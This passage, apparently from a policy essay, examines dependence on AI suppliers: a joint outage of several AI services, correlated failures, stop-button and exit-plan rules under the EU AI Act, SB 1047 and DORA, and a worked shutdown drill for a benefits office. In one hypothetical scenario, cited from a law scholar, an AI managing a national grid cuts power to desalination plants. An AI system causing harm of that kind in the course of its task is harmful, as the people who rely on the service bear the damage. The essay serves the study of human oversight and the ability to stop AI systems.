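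OpenAI's statement to WIRED did not mention a surge. A routing error can overload a service without extra visitors. This happened to OpenAI on 14 July, when a mistaken settings change sent web traffic to too few of its computers (OpenAI, 2026). That outage lasted about 40 minutes, not much longer than the one on 3 September. Extra visitors from Claude and Grok could still have made a routing error worse. A count of the requests that reached OpenAI between 6:23 and 7:43 am would help settle whether they did.

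The companies' release schedules are another possible link. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day of the outage. New models bring new settings and extra traffic from curious users, both of which can cause faults, and close rivals tend to release models at about the same time. But none of the companies has given this as a cause, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* rightly warns that the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

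### Why several suppliers may not be several fallbacks

If the Memphis explanation is right, a customer who kept Grok as a fallback for Claude had two contracts that depended partly on the same site. The customer would have had little chance of knowing this in advance. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause companies "cannot accurately assess systemic risk". He advised them to map the infrastructure behind their AI suppliers as well as the suppliers themselves.

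An older model from the same supplier offers even less protection against this kind of failure. When the government had Fable 5 suspended in June, many customers moved to Opus 4.8, which worked well because the order applied only to particular models. On 3 September the fault was in the systems that ran all the models, so Opus 4.8 failed along with Fable 5. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's updates, shows that Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5 were the last two models still having errors at 8:25 am.

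The same is true of different products built on one company's models. On 20 April 2026, LADbible reported that users were having trouble with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, while Grok seemed to be working. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own services were disrupted for about an hour and 40 minutes. Copilot has long used OpenAI's models, so an office that kept it as a fallback for ChatGPT may have been less protected than it thought.

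AI companies also depend on suppliers. On 23 July, a failure during network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Service had begun to recover after three and a half hours when the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks caused a second wave of disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). The incident lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI's customers had no contract with that provider and may never have heard of it.

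Even suppliers that share nothing can fail together if they lack spare capacity for each other's customers. For example, three equal AI services might each handle 100 requests a second and have capacity for 130. If one fails and its users split evenly between the other two, each of those must handle 150. Each service would need 50% spare capacity above its normal load to survive the loss of one, and 200% to survive the loss of two. Few companies will leave that many expensive chips idle. In practice, the surge would be smaller because many users would wait.

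### The arithmetic of failing together

People buy from several suppliers because independent failures rarely coincide. Suppose three services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the share of time when all three are down is

0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125

The customer would be without any service for about 4 seconds a year if the three services failed independently, but for nearly 9 hours a year if a shared cause took down all three 0.1% of the time.

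In the table below, each service is still down 0.5% of the time in total. The last column shows the case where a fifth of this downtime comes from the shared cause.

| Suppliers | Time with no service each year, independent failures | Time with no service each year, a fifth of downtime shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| 2 | 13 minutes | 8.9 hours |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 0.02 seconds | 8.8 hours |

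A second supplier is well worth having even with the shared cause, because it cuts downtime by about four-fifths. But a third saves only about another eight minutes a year, and a fourth about two seconds. A customer who already has two suppliers would gain far more by finding a supplier in a different data centre, or by keeping some people who can do the work.

The likelihood that the September outage was a coincidence depends heavily on the assumed error rate. At 0.5%, three independent services would overlap for only about 4 seconds a year, so 34 minutes of overlap would take about 500 years to accumulate, which makes a coincidence look almost impossible. If each service had errors 2% of the time, they would overlap for about 4 minutes a year and reach 34 minutes in about eight years. A 2% rate may be plausible for services that often have partial faults.

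Failures also cluster at busy times. The overlaps of June 2024, April 2026 and September 2026 all happened in the morning on the American west coast, when much of Europe is still at work. If the three services in the example failed only during the same quarter of the day, their expected overlap would be 16 times as long, or about a minute a year, even if they shared no equipment. So the outage alone does not prove that the three companies shared a supplier.

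### How concentrated the suppliers are

Nobody publishes a figure for how often AI suppliers share a data centre, but British regulators have measured how heavily customers rely on the same few companies. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (2024) asked financial firms to name their outside suppliers for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The top three accounted for 44% of the AI model suppliers named and 73% of the cloud suppliers, which rent out computing over the internet. The Competition and Markets Authority (2025) found in its *Cloud services market investigation* that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services.

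These figures probably understate how much firms depend on the same suppliers. A bank that uses Claude and a bank that rents computers directly from Amazon would appear to have different suppliers, even though Anthropic runs some of its models on Amazon's computers.

Concentration does not make a joint failure certain, however. Amazon and Microsoft each run many separate data centres, and a fault in one does not necessarily spread to the rest. A large supplier may also fail less often than the small one a firm would otherwise choose. The firm might then be better off in an ordinary year but more likely to fail on the same day as all its competitors.

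### How little harm the September outage did

The outage ended within hours, and no lasting harm has been reported. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. It mentioned only that Slovenians could not use ChatGPT to correct their writing and that programmers had to write code themselves again. The OECD entry lists the harm as loss of access to the services. OpenAI warned some users that they might have to pair their phones with Codex again.

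Dai told ITPro that even short interruptions can have "cascading impacts" across a business, but he was speaking generally and gave no example from that morning. A defender of the off switch can fairly say that three leading AI services failed together during working hours and most of their users managed without them.

The outage was a mild test, though, because many requests still got through and everyone had good reason to expect the services back the same day. The sensible response for most people was to take a break or do something else. Hardly anybody had to find staff, rebuild a workflow or bring back an old procedure, so we can learn almost nothing about restoration time from the outage.

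### CrowdStrike and Microsoft 365

Restoration was much harder in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. They caused so much disruption because many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet installed it, but those that had already crashed could not reliably stay on long enough to download a repair. In many cases a technician had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on computers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its affected software was running again by 25 July, six days after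 the failure. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its rivals and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

The repair was simple, but every affected organisation needed technicians on the same day. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or a full day's work for more than 260,000 people. If only one company's machines had crashed, it could have called in contractors from across the city, but on 19 July those contractors had other customers, and many organisations had to rely mostly on their own staff.

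CrowdStrike's software was not AI, and a cloud-based AI service is easier to restore because its supplier can repair it centrally. The repaired computers also went straight back to using CrowdStrike, so no work permanently returned to people. But the failure shows that repairs can take days even when the source of the problem is stopped in just over an hour, and that a repair that is easy on one machine becomes difficult when millions need it at once.

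A central service can also stay down for much longer than Claude did. In a newspaper column, *Did AI break the internet this month?*, the consultant Hardy (2026) describes the failure of Microsoft 365, an office software package that includes email, on 12 and 13 November 2026. Citing Microsoft's incident report, she says it lasted just under 24 hours and kept most users out of their mailboxes. The news agency AFP noted problems in at least 74 countries and territories. This second-hand account of an email failure offers little evidence about dependence on AI, but it suggests that it is reasonable to plan for a full day without a major supplier.

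### When a whole sector has to stop

A deliberate shutdown of an AI system used across a whole sector would be as large as these failures, with no guarantee that the system would return. For example, a regulator might find a serious fault in the system shared by the 200 housing offices described earlier and order them all to stop using it.

Suppose each office needs five temporary caseworkers and the agencies have 150 available. An office that stopped alone could easily find its five, but if all 200 stopped together they would need 1,000, and the agencies could meet only 15% of the demand. The offices also couldn't borrow staff from each other, as they might after a local fire, because neighbouring offices would have the same backlog.

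If the order covers only one company's system, the offices can switch to a competitor, but they would hit a similar limit. The competitor has to connect its system to each office's records, test the rankings and train the staff. If it can set up ten offices a month, it would have a single new customer running within weeks, but if 200 offices switched at once, the last would wait 20 months.

An office could therefore test its exit plan honestly and still get the wrong answer. If it alone switched off the system for a month, hired five caseworkers and cleared its queue, it would reasonably record a short restoration time. That time would be right for a fault in its own installation but much too short for an order that covered everyone. A regulator who combined 200 such tests would also underestimate the time needed under such an order.

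A regulator has options that a single office lacks. She could send the 150 caseworkers to the families in most urgent need rather than to the offices that pay most. If about 15% of cases are urgent, those caseworkers might be enough to prevent the worst harm while the other cases wait. She could also relax deadlines for every office so that none is penalised for being slow.

The regulator could also stagger the shutdown. The 150 caseworkers can cover 30 offices at a time. If each office needs six months to recruit and train permanent staff, she could move all 200 offices back to human ranking in seven rounds without leaving any short of staff. That would take three and a half years, and some offices would still be using the faulty system for the first three years.

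## What the law requires: stop buttons and exit plans

A regulator that wants to remove a faulty AI system from 200 offices needs a way to stop it and another way to get the work done. In the European Union, the AI Act will require that people can stop certain AI systems, and a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires financial firms to plan for leaving a technology supplier. Neither requirement obliges an organisation to keep people who could do the work themselves.

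### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. A system that helps decide who receives welfare benefits would normally count. The current text of the human oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure", which must allow it "to come to a halt in a safe state". EU trading firms already have broadly the same duty for their algorithms.

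A robot arm is in a safe state when it has stopped moving and isn't about to drop anything. A safe state is harder to define for a benefits system, because the software can halt without any technical fault while 2,000 people wait for money they need for rent. Article 14 covers the condition of the system after the halt, but not who decides the claims.

Another part of the article comes closer to requiring reversibility. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular case, and to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. This implies that the office needs some people who can still judge claims themselves, since they couldn't sensibly override decisions otherwise. But one person who overrides three of 2,000 decisions a week may be enough for oversight, even though she could not make the rest herself.

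These duties do not apply yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act just before then, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
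| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not change the wording on the stop button, but they allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for some systems built into products, if product safety law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and which duties.

### California's full-shutdown clause

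The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed a more detailed duty on developers of very large models, initially those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so it never became law.

Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The developer would not have had to be able to stop copies that outsiders had downloaded and were running on their own computers. It would also have had to describe in writing, in detail, the conditions under which it would shut the model down.

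The bill also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure", which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. In terms of the earlier rule for using the switch, the developer would have had to consider other people's withdrawal cost as well as its own.

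This was sensible, but it gave the job to a company that would know little about the disruption a shutdown would cause. A hospital might use the model through a software firm that rents it from a cloud provider, and the developer may not know that the hospital exists. The bill did not require the hospital to tell anyone that it depended on the model, or to keep a fallback. The developer would not have had to consider disruption until the moment of shutdown, when it was too late for the hospital to prepare. A developer reluctant to stop could also have cited the clause as a reason to wait, and sometimes waiting would have been right.

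### What a bank must document and test

DORA (text on EUR-Lex) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial firms in the EU. It does not cover hospitals or benefits offices. Its rules apply to digital services in general, which would normally include an AI model that a bank rents over the internet. The strictest rules apply to services that support "critical or important functions", roughly those whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.

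Suppose a bank wants to rent an AI model to decide on loans, and treats lending as a critical or important function. Before it signs, Article 29 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires it to assess whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable" and whether the bank would have several important contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. The bank must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. If the supplier may use subcontractors, the bank must consider the risks, including whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. A careful bank might also ask whether Claude and Grok, for example, share a data centre.

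The bank must then keep a register of all its contracts for digital services, report new ones to its supervisor every year, and tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a critical function. Its contracts must let it leave if, for example, the supplier seriously breaks the law or turns out to have weak security.

Article 28 requires the bank to have an exit strategy in case the supplier fails, its service gets worse or the contract ends. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or giving customers a worse service. It must document its exit plans, review them periodically and make sure they are "sufficiently tested".

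Taken literally, this standard requires a restoration time of practically zero, because the bank must be able to leave without any disruption. But Article 28 sets no maximum restoration time and prescribes no particular test. A bank might rehearse the entire move with real loan applications, or its managers might spend an afternoon talking through the plan. These would produce very different evidence about whether the bank could leave.

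Some small investment firms, payment companies and pension funds have lighter rules, but they must still identify the suppliers they depend on most, keep plans for restoring their important functions, and test those plans regularly. Article 28's duty to have an exit strategy has no exception for them, though it applies in proportion to a firm's size and risks.

The bank's contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves. That would allow a phase-out like the Pentagon's, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. DORA makes some provision for this kind of event in Article 15, which requires supervisors to write standards so that firms' continuity tests cover a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, "political risks in the respective providers' jurisdictions". After June, those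 risks are clearly relevant to a European bank that relies on an American model.

### Whether another AI supplier satisfies DORA

Under Article 28, a bank must prepare to transfer the service and its data "to alternative providers or reincorporate them in-house". A bank can therefore meet this duty without any human loan officers if it can move its loan decisions to another company's AI or to an AI model running on its own computers.

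This rule is reasonable for DORA's purpose, which is to keep financial firms working when their technology fails. A customer waiting for a mortgage would rather have a decision from another company's AI than no decision. Switching suppliers is also the right remedy when the problem is the supplier's security, prices or bankruptcy.

An exit plan that switches a bank to another AI model is the wrong remedy when the bank needs to stop using AI for the task. If a regulator found that all the leading models turned down certain applicants for reasons nobody could defend, even a thorough, well-tested plan could move the bank to a model with the same fault.

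DORA's duties also apply to each firm separately. Fifty banks could each have a sound plan that names the same second supplier, and they would be in the same position as the 200 housing offices. Supervisors can ask to see the registers, and European authorities directly oversee the suppliers they consider most critical. But the registers list banks' existing contracts, so a supervisor would have to compare exit plans to find out how many banks were counting on the same fallback.

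The exit duty would not apply to an AI system that a bank develops itself, because the bank has no outside supplier to leave, although general rules on continuity would still apply. But such a bank may be just as short of loan officers as one that buys its AI.

### Who may order a halt, and what happens afterwards

A bank knows who decides whether to leave its supplier, but for many other AI systems the law doesn't make clear who may order a stop. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that the authority to order a stop matters as much as the button. He treats stopping as something institutions do, which requires deciding what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts.

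Even on an escalator, making the stop button more visible reduces the risk that nobody will press it in an emergency but increases the risk that someone will misuse it. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Transit officials in Washington once chose not to publicise their escalators' stop buttons because they feared that pranksters would press them and make people fall.

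Professionals also fail to use the stops available to them. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. An official with the power to halt an AI system that thousands of people rely on would probably be at least as reluctant to use it.

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. He found no American law specific to AI that lets an official halt a system in operation, so in June the government had to use export controls. He writes that organisations in the EU using a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to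 think it presents a risk, but that the AI Act does not specify who may order this or on what evidence. This criticism is a little harsh, since the Act also lets national authorities restrict or withdraw dangerous systems.

He also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have, they mostly lacked legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and a technical means of stopping the system in cases involving vehicles and robots. The 80% figure does not measure how often people fail to stop dangerous AI in general, because systems stopped before they do harm are unlikely to appear in a database of harms.

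Older industries offer some guidance. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the explosion or leak that the operators were trying to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. A benefits office could likewise give a caseworker who notices strange refusals the right to recommend a shutdown, and give a named person who understands the consequences the authority to order one.

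Perez also considers what remains after a successful halt, which can include scheduled tasks and instructions an AI agent has already sent. Someone has to deal with each of them. In one of his scenarios, a system managing a country's electricity has cut the power to its desalination plants, the population's only source of drinking water. Stopping the system still leaves the plants down for days. He proposes legal duties to keep systems stoppable, emergency powers to order a halt, and preparations for when a stop comes too late or halts only part of a system. An organisation that depends on AI also needs to prepare for losing the system when a stop succeeds.

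### A withdrawal test for a benefits office

An organisation can test whether it is prepared for an AI shutdown by withdrawing the AI from a small share of its work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits office receives 2,000 claims a week. An AI system prepares all the decisions, and 25 caseworkers check and sign them. Another 15 handle appeals and home visits, which could wait in an emergency, so a shutdown would leave the office with 40 people to decide 2,000 claims a week.

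For twelve weeks, the office picks 200 claims a week at random, a tenth of the total, and gives them to four caseworkers who can't see the AI's output. Four is a tenth of the 40 people available in a shutdown, and using more would overstate how many claims the office could handle without the AI. The office chooses the four at random instead of asking for volunteers. They work from the benefit rules, without a checklist drawn from the AI's past decisions, and write down a reason for every refusal.

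The office sets its limits before it starts, because managers who chose them afterwards could easily talk themselves into accepting whatever had happened. It uses the earlier rule for the switch. It wants to be able to stop the system when there is a 10% chance of a fault that would do €12 million of harm, so withdrawal must cost no more than €1.2 million. Each week without a restored service costs €200,000, so the team must restore it within six weeks. The service counts as restored when the team decides claims at least as fast as they arrive and gets no more than 5% of them wrong. The backlog must never exceed 400 claims, or two weeks' work.

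| Weeks | Claims received | Claims decided | Backlog at the end | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 800 | 520 | 280 | 9% |
| 5–8 | 800 | 820 | 260 | 6% |
| 9–12 | 800 | 880 | 180 | 4% |

The team catches up with new claims in the sixth week, and the backlog peaks at 300, within the limit. But errors stay above 5% until the ninth week, so restoration takes eight weeks instead of six. At that speed, withdrawal would cost €1.6 million, and the office should leave a suspect system running until the chance of the fault reaches about 13%.

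The office failed the test, though not disastrously, and now knows what to fix. Its caseworkers reached the required speed before the required accuracy, so regular practice on difficult claims would probably help more than extra staff. The final error rate is also uncertain, because an observed 4% in 880 decisions is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2.7% to 5.3%. That uncertainty is one reason to repeat the test. Staff turnover is another, since next year's four caseworkers may never have decided a claim without the AI.

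### What the test would cost

The test itself is cheap. With the AI, 200 claims a week occupy two and a half caseworkers, so the office pays for one and a half extra people for twelve weeks. If each costs €60,000 a year, that is about €21,000, plus the cost of checking the decisions.

Keeping enough people for a real shutdown can be much more expensive. If the 15 caseworkers on appeals and visits were instead kept idle as a reserve, they would cost €900,000 a year. Suppose a shutdown comes once in ten years, and the office would need 26 weeks to recruit and recover without them, rather than eight with them. The reserve would then save €3.6 million per shutdown, or an average of €360,000 a year. It would be poor value unless shutdowns came at least every four years.

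This leaves out the value of being able to act early. If restoration takes 26 weeks, the office should switch off only when the chance of the fault reaches 43%, instead of 13%, and some faults would do their damage before then. Still, the critics of spare staff have a good point. The office in the example can afford its fallback mainly because the 15 do useful work that can wait, and an organisation with no such work may have to accept a longer restoration time.

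### Whether a drill harms the people it serves

If the AI is better than the staff, some people will be worse off because they were in the test. The four caseworkers make about 131 wrong decisions in twelve weeks. If the AI normally gets 3% wrong, it would have made about 67 on the same number of claims. Around 65 more households would get a wrong decision because of a precaution the office may never need.

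The office can prevent most of this by letting the AI decide the same claims in the background and having a senior caseworker review every disagreement before a letter goes out. The caseworker's original answer still counts as the result of the test. Delays are harder to prevent, but the office could return any claim still undecided after two weeks to the normal process and record it as one the team failed to decide.

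Hospitals have a harder problem. On the illustrative figures used earlier for colonoscopy, switching off the AI would send about eight more patients in every hundred home with an undetected adenoma, even with doctors in good practice. A colleague could watch the AI's markings on a display hidden from the doctor and point out anything missed before the examination ends. Where no such check is possible and the AI is much better than the doctors, a hospital should probably not run drills on patients. Its doctors can practise on recordings of old examinations with known answers, which would test their accuracy but not how many patients they could see in a week.

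### What a small drill cannot reproduce

In a test on a tenth of the claims, the AI still handles the rest. Departments that plan their budgets from its output still receive most of it, so the test won't show what would fail if the AI were switched off. The four caseworkers also know the test ends in twelve weeks, and they can ask colleagues for help.

Even when many offices run the drill at once, it can hide the fact that they rely on the same fallback staff if each office tests only a small share of its cases. In the earlier example, 200 housing offices needed 1,000 temporary caseworkers in a full shutdown, and the agencies had 150. If all 200 offices withdrew the AI from a tenth of their cases in the same month, they would need only 100. Every office would get its staff and might pass the drill, although a full shutdown would leave them 850 caseworkers short.

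The drill would have to cover more than 15% of cases before any office noticed a shortage. To avoid putting that many families through it, a regulator can run small drills only to measure how many caseworkers each office needs. She can then add up the full requirement and ask the agencies how many caseworkers they have.
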